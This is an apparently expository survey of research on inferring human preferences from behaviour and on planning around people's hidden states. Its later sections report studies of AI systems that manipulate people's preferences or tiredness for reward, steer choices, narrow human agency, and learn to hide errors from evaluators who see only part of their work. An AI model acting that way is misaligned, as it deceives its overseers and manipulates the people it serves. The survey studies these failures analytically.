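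*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg et al., 2023) describes a class of tasks in which we need to know someone's mental state but have data only on their behaviour. It compares these tasks to sonar. A submarine commander can measure how long a sound takes to return, but needs physics to convert that time into a distance. The paper argues that behaviour usually needs a similar conversion, even though it seems not to.

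Their main example is a fictional "smart pantry" that learns what its owner eats and restocks itself. The owner can't resist Doritos, so they keep only a few small bags in the house. They always finish the bags, so the pantry orders larger ones, then more of them. Its predictions are excellent, but the owner ends up eating far more Doritos than they want to. The manufacturer loses too, because it makes its money from satisfied owners, not from Doritos. More data would make the predictions more accurate without fixing the problem.

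Two of the researchers took part in an audit that found something similar on Facebook. Its Feed algorithm ranks friends' posts by how likely the user is to engage with them. In the United States, it ranked posts by white users' Black friends lower than posts by their white friends, and did the reverse for Black users. In India, it ranked posts by Hindu users' Muslim friends lower. The pattern remained after the researchers controlled for how much the content interested the user. Yet when asked, users said they valued both groups' posts about equally.

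Kleinberg et al. attribute this bias to automatic behaviour, since people scroll quickly and may favour their own group without meaning to. The algorithm that suggests new friends didn't show the same pattern, and people think more carefully before adding a friend. In a laboratory version, time pressure seemed to increase the bias. This is good evidence that haste matters, but it doesn't show which choices express what people value. Time pressure may stop people from acting on their values, or from hiding a preference they would be embarrassed to admit.

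The same problem arises when a machine learns from experts. Radiologists' errors may be as much as 25 per cent more common at the end of a shift than at the beginning, and an algorithm that learns to reproduce their diagnoses will also reproduce the errors they make when tired. When Kleinberg et al. wrote, they knew of no medical algorithm that allowed for fatigue. Their other example is baseball umpires, who call strikes in an irregular oval although the rulebook defines a rectangle, so a robot umpire that learned from their calls would learn the oval.

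The experts' cases are easier than the pantry in one respect, because we know what the expert is trying to get right. The rulebook defines a strike, and a patient either has the disease or doesn't, whereas nothing outside the pantry's owner determines the right amount of Doritos. Checking the expert's answer may still be hard, because even a biopsy result is usually a pathologist's judgement.

Kleinberg et al. propose several partial remedies, including comparing behaviours that differ in how automatic they are, such as clicking on an article and commenting on it. Suppose that clicks score 8 on a scale of automaticity and show a 12-point bias towards the user's own group, while comments score 4 and show a 6-point bias. A straight line through these results would reach zero bias at zero automaticity, but a curve that flattens out might still leave a bias of 4. The data contain no behaviour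 less automatic than commenting, so we need a psychological theory to choose between the two.

Another remedy is to survey a few people and apply the results to many. A survey might show that 50-year-olds deeply regret eating more than a handful of Doritos a week and that teenage athletes mostly don't, and the pantry could treat other customers accordingly. Partial knowledge also helps. Search engines improved after eye-tracking studies showed that people click on high-ranked results partly because of their position. A pantry could similarly restock vegetables as usual but treat the rapid disappearance of Doritos as ambiguous evidence of what people want.

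These remedies mostly rely on people's more deliberate choices and answers. Kleinberg et al. define preferences as what people would choose if they chose more deliberately and consciously, and they doubt that anyone can measure "true" preferences.

### Two systems in one person

Peysakhovich (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2*, gives deliberation a formal role in IRL. The model uses a well-known division of the mind into a fast, automatic system 1 and a slow, deliberate system 2. They have separate reward functions, r₁ and r₂, and separate discount factors, γ₁ and γ₂, with γ₁ lower because system 1 is more short-sighted. System 2 can override system 1, but this takes effort. The cost of choosing action a is

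C(a) = ψ [r₁(a\*) − r₁(a)]

Here a\* is the best action according to r₁, and ψ measures how hard it is to override system 1. The person chooses the action with the highest value of

V(a) = r₂(a) − C(a)

In the study's example, a dieter chooses between a doughnut and a kale smoothie. The doughnut is worth 1 to system 1 and −1 to system 2, while the smoothie is worth 0 to system 1 and 1 to system 2. When the dieter will eat immediately, V is −1 for the doughnut and 1 − ψ for kale, so they choose kale only if ψ is at most 2. When they are choosing for tomorrow, discounting shrinks system 1's values more than system 2's, and the limit rises to 2γ₂/γ₁. If γ₁ is 0.6 and γ₂ is 0.99, the limit is 3.3, so someone with a ψ of 3 will eat a doughnut today and order kale for tomorrow.

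A single immediate choice can't reveal the two systems separately. The term r₁(a\*) is the same whatever the person does, so they choose the action with the highest r₂(a) + ψr₁(a). If ψ is 5, this sum is 4 for the doughnut and 1 for kale, and the dieter looks like someone who just prefers doughnuts.

Choices made in advance are more informative. When the dieter chooses two days ahead, the sums become 0.82 for the doughnut and 0.98 for kale, so they order kale. A rational person with one reward function and one discount factor would never reverse their preference like this. If we already know the rewards and discount factors, we can also infer from a reversal between one and two days that ψ is between 3.3 and 5.4. But ψ and r₁ affect choices only through their product, so we can't distinguish a strong temptation from weak self-control.

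For plans with several steps, Peysakhovich considers two versions of system 1. The naive version evaluates each step as if the person will give in from the next step onwards. The sophisticated version takes into account that system 2 will keep overriding system 1, and the person then maximises V₂ + ψV₁, where V₁ and V₂ are the two systems' long-run values. On a grid with a doughnut and kale, naive walkers keep well away from the doughnut on their way to the kale, while sophisticated walkers pass one step away from it.

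Peysakhovich simulated 50 noisy walks from each starting square and gave every algorithm the true discount factors. Standard IRL inferred that the walkers liked doughnuts, because those who started near the doughnut ate it. An assistant using this result would offer the dieter a doughnut rather than nothing. The two-system algorithms correctly inferred that only system 1 favoured doughnuts when they assumed the right kind of walker. The sophisticated algorithm also ranked the snacks correctly for naive walkers, but the naive algorithm was wrong about sophisticated walkers.

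The model can also describe the snack machine, and it adds a mechanism to the fatigue reading. Suppose system 2 prefers fruit by 3, system 1 prefers crisps by 1, and tiredness raises ψ from 0.80 to 4.73. The person then favours fruit by 2.20 when rested and crisps by 1.73 when tired, as before.

We can conclude that the crisps make the person worse off only if we also assume that r₂ represents what they truly want, as Peysakhovich acknowledges. Under the appearances reading, that assumption is false, because the person deliberates about how the snack will look to others and their quick choice reflects what they truly want.

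### Is there a rational agent beneath the errors?

Economists face the same issue when they use people's preferences to judge policies. When someone's choices are inconsistent, economists often try to work out what the person would have chosen without errors of reasoning, which is called preference purification. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, who popularised "nudging" people towards better choices, describe error-free choosers as having full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that preference purification treats a person as a rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell.

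There is evidence that people's preferences depend on how someone asks for them. In one experiment, students choosing between a coffee mug and various sums of money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Other students, who were first given the mug and then offered the chance to sell it, valued it at a median of $7.12. Both groups could go home with the same things. The results don't show whether $7.12 was too high or $3.12 too low.

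Asking a more neutral question may not reveal what the person wants. For some pairs of options, people tend to pick one in a direct choice but put a higher price on the other. *'On the Econ within'* (2016), a later reply by Infante and colleagues to a critic, points out that neither method is obviously biased. People seem to use different mental operations for the two tasks, which suggests that they construct at least some of their preferences while answering.

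There are limits to the preferences people construct, though. Presumably nearly every student would have taken the mug over ten cents, and $100 over the mug. Bernheim and Rangel, two economists whose proposal Infante and colleagues discuss, would respect a preference only if it stays the same however the question is put. For someone with both median valuations, this rule ranks the mug above $3 and below $8, but doesn't rank it against $5. To rank more options, Bernheim and Rangel suggest discarding choices that people made when they couldn't pay attention or process information properly, which means somebody has to decide which choices those are.

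Infante and colleagues test the idea of a hidden rational agent with a thought experiment. Joe goes to a cafeteria and takes cake or fruit, whichever is displayed more prominently. SuperReasoner has the same feelings as Joe, but also has perfect self-control, Einstein's intelligence and all available information. He knows exactly how each snack would affect his health and how much he would enjoy it.

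But suppose reasoning can't settle how much enjoyment is worth how much health. SuperReasoner then has no overall preference but still feels drawn to the snack at the front, and he makes no error of reasoning if he takes it. So his choices can depend on the display, just as Joe's do. If we insist that a rational person must have a fixed preference, SuperReasoner can invent one, but we would learn nothing about Joe from it.

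The argument depends on assuming that reasoning leaves the matter open. Infante and colleagues defend this assumption by saying they know of no argument that a method for settling it exists. They have therefore shown only that a person may have no hidden ranking to recover, not that nobody ever has one. They accept that some mistakes are clear, such as paying more than necessary for the same electricity because the tariffs are confusing.

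In their view, system 2 can't stand in for the rational agent. It evolved later than system 1, and its main job may be to help when system 1 runs into difficulty, so we can't assume that it has consistent preferences of its own. They think two-system models may be reasonable for drug users who repeatedly try and fail to quit, but are more doubtful about everyday inconsistencies. Peysakhovich's experiment can't settle this, because its simulated dieters had a complete r₂ by design.

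Infante and colleagues also examine a method for doctors who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. The patient once answered a survey about risky treatments, but the answers contradict the standard theory of choice under risk. The method estimates how far the patient's weighting of probabilities and losses departs from that theory, then treats the difference as a bias and removes it. But a patient who hears that a risk is 1 per cent knows how large the risk is, and may give it more weight than the theory allows.

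Infante and colleagues would accept the calculation as "regularisation". The doctor needs consistent numbers to make a decision and so constructs them, much as an economist mapping unemployment may have to assign one address to a person with two homes. This seems the most honest description when someone has to act and can't ask again. The doctor gets an answer without claiming to have found the patient's hidden wishes.

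### Values in the way people divide up situations

Before IRL can infer rewards, a modeller has to decide which states and options to distinguish. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) argues that living agents typically have no correct set of states or reward function independent of their current goals. For example, someone crossing a street needs to notice different things about it than someone looking for a café.

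Aronowitz, in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, argues that the way people divide up possibilities is part of what they value. In one example, Masha grew up in a religious Jewish household but is now an atheist who rejects the dietary laws. When she plans lunch, she still asks herself "meat or dairy?", which can lead to a different meal than "spicy or not?" would. According to Aronowitz, Masha is ambivalent and still partly values her former way of life. She could resolve the ambivalence by changing either her categories or her explicit values.

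How someone divides up their options can matter even when their explicit values are clear. In another of Aronowitz's examples, Hamza always picks the option he thinks is best for birds. When he buys windows, he compares single and double panes, although a visible coating would protect birds much better. He knows about coatings but doesn't think to compare coated windows with uncoated ones. An observer who offered him only single and double panes would conclude that he cares about birds, but would miss that he keeps overlooking what harms them.

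There is fairly good evidence that these divisions have sources other than current goals. In one study that Aronowitz cites, French and German speakers watched videos and pressed a key whenever a new event began. The French speakers were more likely to press it when a moving figure changed direction, which matches a difference in how the two languages use verbs. But noticing a turn doesn't mean that a French speaker values turning, and Masha's question may just be an old habit. The study is better evidence that categories influence choices than that they are values. The influence alone is a problem for someone inferring rewards, because a reward function defined over the wrong categories can't represent the choice the person thought they were making.

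### A person as parts in conflict

Some AI alignment researchers raise a different challenge. They model a person as several parts with their own goals, whose interaction produces behaviour, and call the conflict between these parts self-unalignment. On this view, "do what the person wants" is ambiguous, because it could refer to the outcome of the conflict, the parts' separate goals, or what the parts would agree on if they had more time to think.

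An assistant that follows a person's request can act very differently from one that simulates the person's internal debate. Suppose someone asks for help eating better. If the assistant follows the request as far as it can, it might talk them out of every dinner with friends, although part of them cares about those friends and the request didn't reflect that. If the assistant instead simulates a long internal debate, the outcome may depend on which part of the person benefits most from extra reasoning. Health might win because a wish for health is easier to turn into arguments and calculations than a fondness for long dinners.

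The two-system model of the mind produces inner conflict with only two reward functions and a penalty, so inner conflict doesn't prove that people contain separate agents. But any method that combines competing wishes needs a rule for weighting them, and the person may never have chosen one.

### Reflection, consistency and correction

The philosopher Daniel Hausman, whose criticism Infante and colleagues were answering, thinks we can sometimes identify a person's real preference without assuming a rational agent inside them. If Joe generally cares about his health and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges, Hausman concludes that health matters more to Joe than sweets.

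In reply, Infante and colleagues describe a Joe who values health, small pleasures and spontaneity. He regrets the cake when he looks in the mirror, but he might instead have regretted missing out on it if he had brought too little money to the cafeteria and had to settle for fruit. Asking Joe which situation best represents his true self may not help, because his answer could also depend on where we ask him. This is a strong objection to relying on a single expression of regret, but it is weaker when someone regrets the cake everywhere, including in the cafeteria.

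*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification by looking for consistency among a person's attitudes rather than a rational process inside them. It defines purified preferences as those of a version of the person whose attitudes are consistent but who is otherwise as similar to the real person as possible. If someone intends to stay healthy, believes that this requires choosing fruit, and knows the choice is theirs, then consistency requires them to intend to choose fruit. If they intend to eat cake instead, changing that intention would make them consistent.

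Dropping the intention to stay healthy would also make the person consistent. Each solution changes one attitude, and consistency alone doesn't favour either. The paper acknowledges that several consistent versions of a person may be equally close to the real one, and that we need a reason to care about preferences the person doesn't have. It answers the second problem by treating such preferences as fallible evidence of what is good for the person, not as what makes something good for them.

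De Font-Reaulx offers a more constructive kind of consistency, based on the fact that people want many things for the sake of other things. An outcome's value is its intrinsic value plus the value of the changes it makes to the chances of other outcomes. For example, suppose someone values the pleasure of smoking at 3 and an illness at −50. If they think smoking raises their risk of illness by 1 percentage point, smoking is worth 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 to them. If the true increase is 20 points, smoking is worth 3 − 10 = −7. We can therefore estimate what they would want if their beliefs were accurate, without replacing their values with ours.

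This works well when the problem is a false belief and we know the person's more basic values. It doesn't help Joe, who already knows how cake affects his waistline and has to weigh two things he wants for their own sake.

People also correct themselves. The statistician Leonard Savage considered two choices devised by Maurice Allais:

- $500,000 for certain, or a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of $2.5 million, an 89 per cent chance of $500,000 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing;
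- an 11 per cent chance of $500,000, or a 10 per cent chance of $2.5 million.

Like many people, Savage preferred the certain $500,000 in the first choice and the chance of $2.5 million in the second, which violated his own theory of rational choice. He then imagined each choice as a lottery with 100 tickets. In each choice, 89 of the tickets pay the same whichever option one takes, and the other 11 offer the same two options in both choices. Savage concluded that his two choices should match, so he changed the second and felt that he had corrected an error.

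Infante and colleagues reply that Savage could have restored consistency by changing his first choice instead, and that he decided between the two by relying on a feeling about another version of the problem. That is true, but his correction still has some authority that an economist's would lack, because he understood both choices, saw the conflict and decided which one to give up. The correction shows what Savage endorsed after thinking about it, but not that he had held this preference all along.

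### Who decides which state counts?

We could ask the person at the snack machine what it should stock, on both rested and tired evenings. If they always say "only fruit", even while reaching for the crisps, that is good evidence that they endorse fruit, assuming they are sincere. The case is harder if they ask for fruit when rested and crisps when tired, and stand by each answer at the time, because there may be no single endorsed objective to find.

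One rule would be to go with what the person wants in the state they are in most often. They are rested on two evenings in three, so the rule favours fruit. But if a new job raised the chance of staying tired from 0.6 to 0.9, they would be rested on only one evening in three. The rule would then favour crisps, even though what they want in each state has not changed.

Averaging the strength of the preferences avoids this sudden switch and gives a preference for fruit of 0.89 under the original schedule, but it assumes that a unit of preference means the same in both states. If tiredness makes the person choose only a third as reliably, their observed preference for crisps of 1.73 represents a true preference of 5.19, and the average becomes a preference for crisps of 0.26. We can't determine from their choices alone whether to make this adjustment.

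Trusting the calmer state is more attractive because a rested person can consider both sides more carefully, but they may also underestimate what they will need when tired. In Read and van Leeuwen's study of snacks ordered a week ahead, hunger seems to have swayed people who were hungry when they chose, but those who chose just after lunch for a hungry afternoon were also in the wrong state to judge what they would want.

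Sugden has suggested judging policies by the opportunities they give people, without trying to identify the preferences behind their choices. People who know that their choices depend on context may still want others to respect those choices. By Sugden's standard, the snack machine should stock both snacks, which doesn't suit someone who would pay to have the crisps removed.

We could let that person lock the crisps drawer, but we would have to decide when they can unlock it. If the machine accepts instructions only in the morning, the rested person controls the drawer, but if it accepts them at any time, the tired person can unlock it. A record of the person's past snacks doesn't show which rule they would accept.

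## What happens when a machine acts on its model of a person?

A machine that can lock its crisps drawer has to decide whether to do so without knowing if the person in front of it is rested or tired, and its decision affects what they do next.

### Planning around a hidden state

The machine usually treats the person's internal state as another hidden part of the world in a POMDP. It keeps a probability for each possible internal state and updates these probabilities by filtering. It then picks the action with the highest expected reward, allowing for how the person will respond.

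Suppose the person wants fruit every evening. Locking the drawer gains 1 if they are tired, but loses 1 if they are rested, because it annoys them needlessly. If they took crisps last night, the chance that they are tired tonight is 0.52, so locking gains 0.04 on average. If they took fruit, the chance is 0.23 and locking would lose 0.54 on average, so the machine should leave the drawer open. If the machine can ask how tired they are, asking loses 0.1, and they answer truthfully, then asking after a night of crisps and locking only if they are tired gains 0.42 on average. Locking also leaves the machine with less information for tomorrow's decision, because when only fruit is available, tonight's snack reveals nothing about the person's state. A POMDP planner takes this into account because it evaluates actions by the information they provide as well as their direct effects.

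The person's goal can be a hidden variable too. In an assistance game, which Hadfield-Menell et al. introduced in 2016 as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the person and the machine both try to maximise the person's reward function, but only the person knows what it is. The solution is a policy for each of them. You et al. object that real people won't follow a policy computed for them, and that the goal is rarely the only thing hidden from the machine.

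Their alternative gives each possible goal its own automaton and combines these into one large automaton inside the robot's POMDP. Every internal state belongs to one goal, so as the robot infers the person's state, it also infers their goal. Building the automata is difficult because a cooperative person's behaviour depends on the robot's policy, which can't be computed until the automata exist. The researchers first solve the task as if the person also controlled the robot, then use the resulting values to model the person acting alone.

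They tested the method with a computer game in which a person and a robot repair two broken devices. For each repair, the person has to fetch a component and both players must be at the device. The robot doesn't know which device the person prefers to repair first. Ten people played eight rounds with each of three robots. One robot's model assumed that people always choose one of the best actions, and teams with this robot succeeded in 16 per cent of rounds. The other two robots' models allowed for different amounts of human error, and their teams succeeded in 81 and 75 per cent of rounds.

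The players often forgot to fetch a component and had to go back for it. The robot programmed to assume perfect play had no plan for this and got stuck. Allowing for mistakes clearly mattered, but with ten players, the difference between 81 and 75 per cent is too small to show how much error a model should assume. The players also had just two possible goals, which differed only in the order of the repairs.

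### Aggressive and timid drivers

*Improving Automated Driving through Planning with Human Internal States* (Sunberg and Kochenderfer, 2020) measures how much a self-driving car gains from modelling other drivers' hidden traits. In simulation, the car must cross from the rightmost to the leftmost lane of a four-lane freeway within a kilometre. It can observe the exact position and speed of nearby cars, but not their drivers' traits, such as preferred speed, following distance and politeness. An aggressive driver prefers a speed of 38.9 metres per second and a one-second gap behind the car in front, while a timid one prefers 27.8 metres per second and a two-second gap.

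The car weights thousands of guesses about each driver by how well they predict the driver's next move. Sunberg and Kochenderfer compared five planners that make different assumptions about these traits:

| What the planner assumes | Result |
|---|---|
| Every driver is average | Often reaches the lane, but causes many unsafe situations |
| Each driver's traits change at random at every step | Can be very safe, but never reaches the lane more than 80 per cent of the time |
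| The current best estimate of each driver is exactly right | Usually better than the two above, but overconfident |
| The traits are uncertain now but will be known after one step | Better again |
| The traits stay uncertain, and watching the drivers gradually reveals them | Best, or equal best |

The results come from 5,000 simulations at each setting of the trade-off between safety and speed. The full POMDP planner typically either halved the rate of unsafe situations or raised the success rate by half, compared with the two planners that learn nothing about individual drivers.

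When drivers' traits went together, so that a fast driver also followed closely and was impolite, the simplest planner that learns about drivers did nearly as well as a planner that knew all the traits. This is because watching a driver's speed for a few seconds then reveals the other traits. When the traits were independent, the more sophisticated planners did much better than the simplest one, but none came close to the planner that knew all the traits.

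The car did worse when real drivers varied more than its model allowed for, but lost little when they varied less. It therefore seems safer for a planner to start with too wide a range of possible people than too narrow a range. When the model was wrong, a planner with a heavier penalty for unsafe situations caused more of them per trip in some settings, although it caused less hard braking per kilometre. This is probably because the planner's car spent longer on the road waiting for a safe gap, which gave other drivers more time to do something the model hadn't predicted.

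These figures probably overstate the benefit on a real road. The simulated drivers obey the same equations as the planner's model, which other researchers developed to study traffic flow. No cars collide in the simulation, so "unsafe" means that someone brakes hard or drives very slowly. The drivers also have fixed traits and no changing intentions.

In *Interactive Autonomous Navigation with Internal State Inference and Interactivity Estimation*, Li, Isele and colleagues (2023) added drivers' intentions to what the car infers. Their car turns left from a stop sign across traffic that stops only for pedestrians. It learns to infer whether each driver is aggressive or conservative, and whether they intend to yield. It also predicts each driver's path with and without itself in the scene, and uses the difference to estimate how much it can influence that driver. In simulation, the car completed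 more turns and had fewer collisions than the comparison methods.

### People who adapt to the robot

People who work with a robot may change their plans because of what it does. Stefanos Nikolaidis and colleagues studied this by having a person and a robot carry a table out of a room. They can turn the table so that the robot faces either the door or the room. Facing the door is better because the robot's sensors can detect the exit accurately, but the person may not know this and may start turning the table the other way.

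*Formalizing Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation via a Bounded Memory Based Model* (Nikolaidis, Kuznetsov and colleagues, 2016) describes the person as a small probabilistic automaton. At each step, the person follows one of the possible plans and infers the robot's plan from the last k steps only. If the two plans differ, the person switches to the robot's plan with probability α and otherwise keeps their own. The model assumes that α, the person's adaptability, is constant throughout the task.

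The robot can't see α, but it can learn about α by disagreeing with the person. Suppose it starts with equal probabilities for five values of α: 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. It turns the table its own way, and the person doesn't follow. A person refuses with probability 1 − α, so Bayes' rule changes the five probabilities to 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. The chance that the person will switch next time falls from 50 to 25 per cent. After a second refusal, it falls to 17 per cent. At some point, further disagreement isn't worth it and the robot gives in.

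People rated this robot as more trustworthy than one that always insisted on the better plan, though the evidence was weak (p = 0.048). *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa, 2017), a longer account, reports that teams also performed better with this robot than with one that simply adapted to the person, and that people's trust in the robot did not suffer.

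*Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues, 2017) let the robot speak in an online version of the task. Sixty per cent of participants switched to the robot's plan when it could only act, and all of them did when it could also give instructions such as "Let's rotate the table clockwise". Participants trusted the robot about as much in both cases. Telling people "I think I know the best way of doing the task" was less effective than giving instructions, because many doubted this. The model therefore needs a separate number for how readily someone follows the robot's instructions, which may differ from how readily they follow its actions.

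Carrying a table requires cooperation, so a robot that ignores a stubborn person makes no progress. *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues, 2017) studies a task that the robot can complete without the person's cooperation. A person uses a joystick to direct a robot arm towards one of two bottles, but only the robot's own actions move the arm. A robot rewarded only for the task would ignore the joystick, so the study added a penalty for disagreement. The robot received 11 points for reaching the better bottle and 10 for reaching the other, and lost 0.32 for each step of clear disagreement. The extra point for the better bottle offsets about three steps of disagreement.

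The 51 participants first chose a bottle, and the researchers then defined the other one as better. With the adaptive robot, 9 of 16 people went for the robot's bottle in the last of three trials, and 12 did so at least once. With a robot that followed the person's preference, 15 of 17 went for their own bottle every time. People trusted the adaptive robot significantly more than one that always went for its own choice. Trust did not differ significantly between the adaptive robot and the one that followed the person's preference, though a moderate difference could easily go undetected in groups this small.

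In the experiment, the robot changed people's choices without losing much of their trust. This doesn't show that the people benefited, because the bottles were placed symmetrically and one was better only in the robot's reward function. The same method would have led people to a worse bottle just as well.

*Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs* (Çelikok, Oliehoek and Kaski, 2022) gives the person more control. The machine proposes each action, and the person can always override it with some effort. In one example, someone asks a self-driving car to take them to a vegan restaurant, but the shortest route passes a doughnut shop. The car's model predicts that the person will take the wheel when they see the shop, so the car makes a detour.

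The earlier doughnut example shows when this works. One step from the shop, the doughnut is worth 0.5 more to the person than the restaurant, so they will take the wheel if the penalty for doing so is less than 0.5. If the car proposes the detour when the restaurant is seven steps away, the two extra steps reduce the restaurant's discounted value from 1.25 to 1, so the person will overrule the detour only if the penalty is less than 0.25. With a penalty of 0.3, they accept the detour and never reach the shop. Çelikok and colleagues found in simulations that a machine could learn such biases and steer people towards better decisions, if the penalty for overriding it was high enough.

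A car that earned a commission on doughnuts could use the same model to choose a route that passes the shop. Letting the person override the car wouldn't prevent this, because they would accept the shorter route and take the wheel only to stop for a doughnut.

### When changing the person pays

When a machine's plan includes a person's internal state as a variable, any action that changes that state may be a way to earn reward. Suppose the snack machine earns money from crisps and can send messages that keep the person up at night. If the messages are as tiring as the new job in the earlier example, the person is rested on only one evening in three and takes about 180 bags of crisps over 300 evenings instead of 105. The machine can end up exhausting its customers without anyone programming it to, as long as its model includes the effect of messages on tiredness and of tiredness on crisp sales.

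Armstrong and Mindermann tried to define when a machine's action overrides a person's preferences, using the pairs of planner and reward function from their theorem. After a manipulative advertising campaign, for example, the person is rational and now wants the product under one pair. Under another, they want what they always wanted, but the campaign has disabled their planner. Both pairs fit everything the person does. Their criterion is that, given a particular pair, an action overrides the person's reward function if it puts the person in a situation where their own behaviour leads to high regret.

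We can apply this criterion to the late-night messages, again counting a loss of 2 for every wrong snack. If the person wants fruit, the messages raise their regret over 300 evenings from 210 to 360, and the machine has overridden their preferences. If they wanted crisps all along, the messages lower their regret from 390 to 240, and the machine has helped them. We therefore can't use the criterion to identify manipulation unless we know what the person wants, which we can't determine from their behaviour.

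This measure also has no natural zero, since the person who wants fruit has a regret of 210 before the machine does anything. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that a machine would also count as overriding someone's preferences if it could make them perfectly rational and didn't.

Even a machine that tries to serve the person can gain by changing them. Suppose a perfectly rational person can get 180 units of what they want. The machine is 99 per cent sure that this is all that counts, but leaves a 1 per cent chance that whatever it makes them want would count as their true goal. It could make them want to press a button every evening, which is very easy to do and would be worth 300 units under the new goal. If the button costs them only one unit of what they wanted before, the expected total is

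0.01 × 300 + 0.99 × 179 = 180.21

This is slightly more than 180, so the machine should change them. A more sensible prior might remove this particular incentive, but the problem is worse if the person makes mistakes. The machine then gains by taking over their decisions and pursuing their original goal perfectly. The regret criterion wouldn't rule this out, because a person under such control has no regret. Armstrong and Mindermann admit that the criterion doesn't capture mental integrity or self-determination.

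### Small nudges over a long time

A machine might also change people gradually, without planning to. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew, 2023) simulates this with a person who repeatedly chooses among four options. It measures agency, the person's control over their own future, by how many options the person still considers.

In the first simulation, the AI system has no influence on the person, who chooses at random among four options. One option always pays 1, and the others pay 4 a quarter of the time, 10 a tenth of the time and 100 a hundredth of the time, so all four are equally good on average. The system estimates the value of each option from the results. The option that pays 10 had the highest estimate for about 31 per cent of the 10,000 choices, and the option that pays 100 for only 18 per cent. Recent luck affects the estimates, so the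 system ranks some options above others even though the person has no preference.

In the next simulation, the values of the options drift at random, as people's tastes do, and the person still chooses all four about equally often. Mitelut and colleagues then add an AI system that recommends the option it estimates to be most valuable and slightly raises that option's value to the person. The nudge is only 1/200 the size of the random influence, but the person ends up choosing one option almost all the time.

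Such a small nudge can matter because it always goes the same way, while random changes partly cancel out. After 10,000 random steps of size 1, a value has typically moved by about 100. A nudge of 1/200 at each step moves it by 50 over the same number of steps. A more valuable option also gets more recommendations, which raise its value further.

The AI system in this simulation is truthful, has no goals of its own and knows the person's initial values exactly. The person earns more reward with it than without it, because the system has raised the value of the option they choose. The influence looks like a success by their new values. The button example has the same problem, since the machine gets credit for satisfying a want it created.

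The simulations show that this can happen, but not how likely it is among real people. The result depends on assuming that recommendations always raise an option's value and that people never get bored, seek variety or resist the advice. Losing an option may also do little harm when the remaining ones are just as good, as they are here, and some people would happily give up the crisps. The harm is clearer if a person's circumstances later change and they need an option they no longer consider.

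Mitelut and colleagues tried two remedies. When the system used only the person's initial values, it still narrowed their choices, but less. A fixed limit on how far it could shift any value preserved those choices better, as one would expect. A program can enforce such a limit in a simulation because it can read the values directly, but with a real person, someone would first have to measure how far the machine had shifted their values, apart from changes that would have happened anyway.

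### Judges who see only part of the work

People also shape AI systems by judging the systems' outputs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training language models, people compare pairs of outputs, an algorithm infers a reward function from their choices, and the AI system trains on that reward. The algorithm needs a model of the evaluator, usually Boltzmann rationality, which assumes that the evaluator can see everything that matters.

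Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, studied an evaluator who sees only some of what an AI system did. The evaluator forms a belief about the rest and rates the output by its average value under that belief. In one example, an AI agent installs software and the evaluator reads the log. The agent can use a command that discards error messages. If a program is missing from the log, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent skipped it or tried to install it, failed and hid the error.

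Suppose, with invented numbers, that a successful installation is worth 6, skipping the installation 0, a failure with a visible error −5, and a hidden failure −6 because the user doesn't know about it. Half of all attempts succeed. The trusting evaluator thinks there is only a 10 per cent chance that a missing message means a hidden error, so they rate a missing message at 0.1 × −6, or −0.6.

| What the agent does | True average value | Average rating |
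|---|---|---|
| Tries, and shows any error | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Tries, and hides any error | 0 | 2.7 |
| Skips the installation | 0 | −0.6 |

Training on these ratings teaches the agent to hide errors because hiding them earns the highest score, even if the agent has no intention to deceive. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. With these numbers, hiding errors stops earning the highest score only if the evaluator thinks the chance of a hidden error is above five in six.

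Suspicion causes a different problem when silence is a good sign. In another example, a successful installation normally leaves no message, but the agent can produce a long, detailed log that the evaluator would rather not read. If success adds 6 to the reward and the long log subtracts 1, the agent should leave no message. But an evaluator who thinks that silence means success only half the time rates silence at 3 and the long log at 5, so the agent learns to produce the log. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification. They compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much work they did, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

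They proved that whenever observations have no random noise and training on the ratings produces a policy that isn't truly the best, at least one of these two problems must occur. The reason is simple. For any policy,

average rating = true value + overestimate − underestimate

If a policy is rated above the best policy but has a lower true value, it must either increase the overestimate or reduce the underestimate in a way that lowers true value. In simulations of the first example, the agent began hiding errors at exactly the level of trust the theory predicted. In simulations of the second, the predictions were right in all but four settings.

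To correct for an evaluator's beliefs, we may need to know some of their values as well as the beliefs themselves. Suppose we know that the evaluator sees a 10 per cent chance of a hidden error. Their rating of −0.6 is then 0.1 times the value of a hidden error plus 0.9 times the value of skipping. If we also know that skipping is worth 0, a hidden error must be worth −6. Without that knowledge, the rating is equally consistent with skipping being worth −1 and a hidden error 3. An agent trained on this second pair of values would hide errors, even though our model of the evaluator's beliefs was correct.

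Lang and colleagues tested the correction in four small cases with a simulated evaluator. Ordinary RLHF never found the best policy, while the version that modelled the evaluator's beliefs found it in three cases. It failed in the fourth, where this kind of ambiguity remained. One of the three successful cases was also ambiguous in theory, and they attribute that success to luck. They also proved that when the feedback leaves no ambiguity, a sufficiently small error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred values.

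This is encouraging, but it would be hard to apply to real evaluators. Their beliefs differ, and nobody forms a belief about every line of a log thousands of lines long. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling what evaluators expect about the few features that matter to them. They assume that the evaluator has no changing internal state, such as a mood, but cite another 2024 study, by Kausik and colleagues, that lets ratings depend on a hidden state of this kind. That might suit an evaluator who has been comparing outputs all day.

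There is evidence that the underlying problem isn't limited to toy examples. Lang and colleagues cite 2024 work by Denison and colleagues and by Wen and colleagues, who found that deceptive behaviour emerged in AI systems when evaluators saw only part of the situation or had little time.

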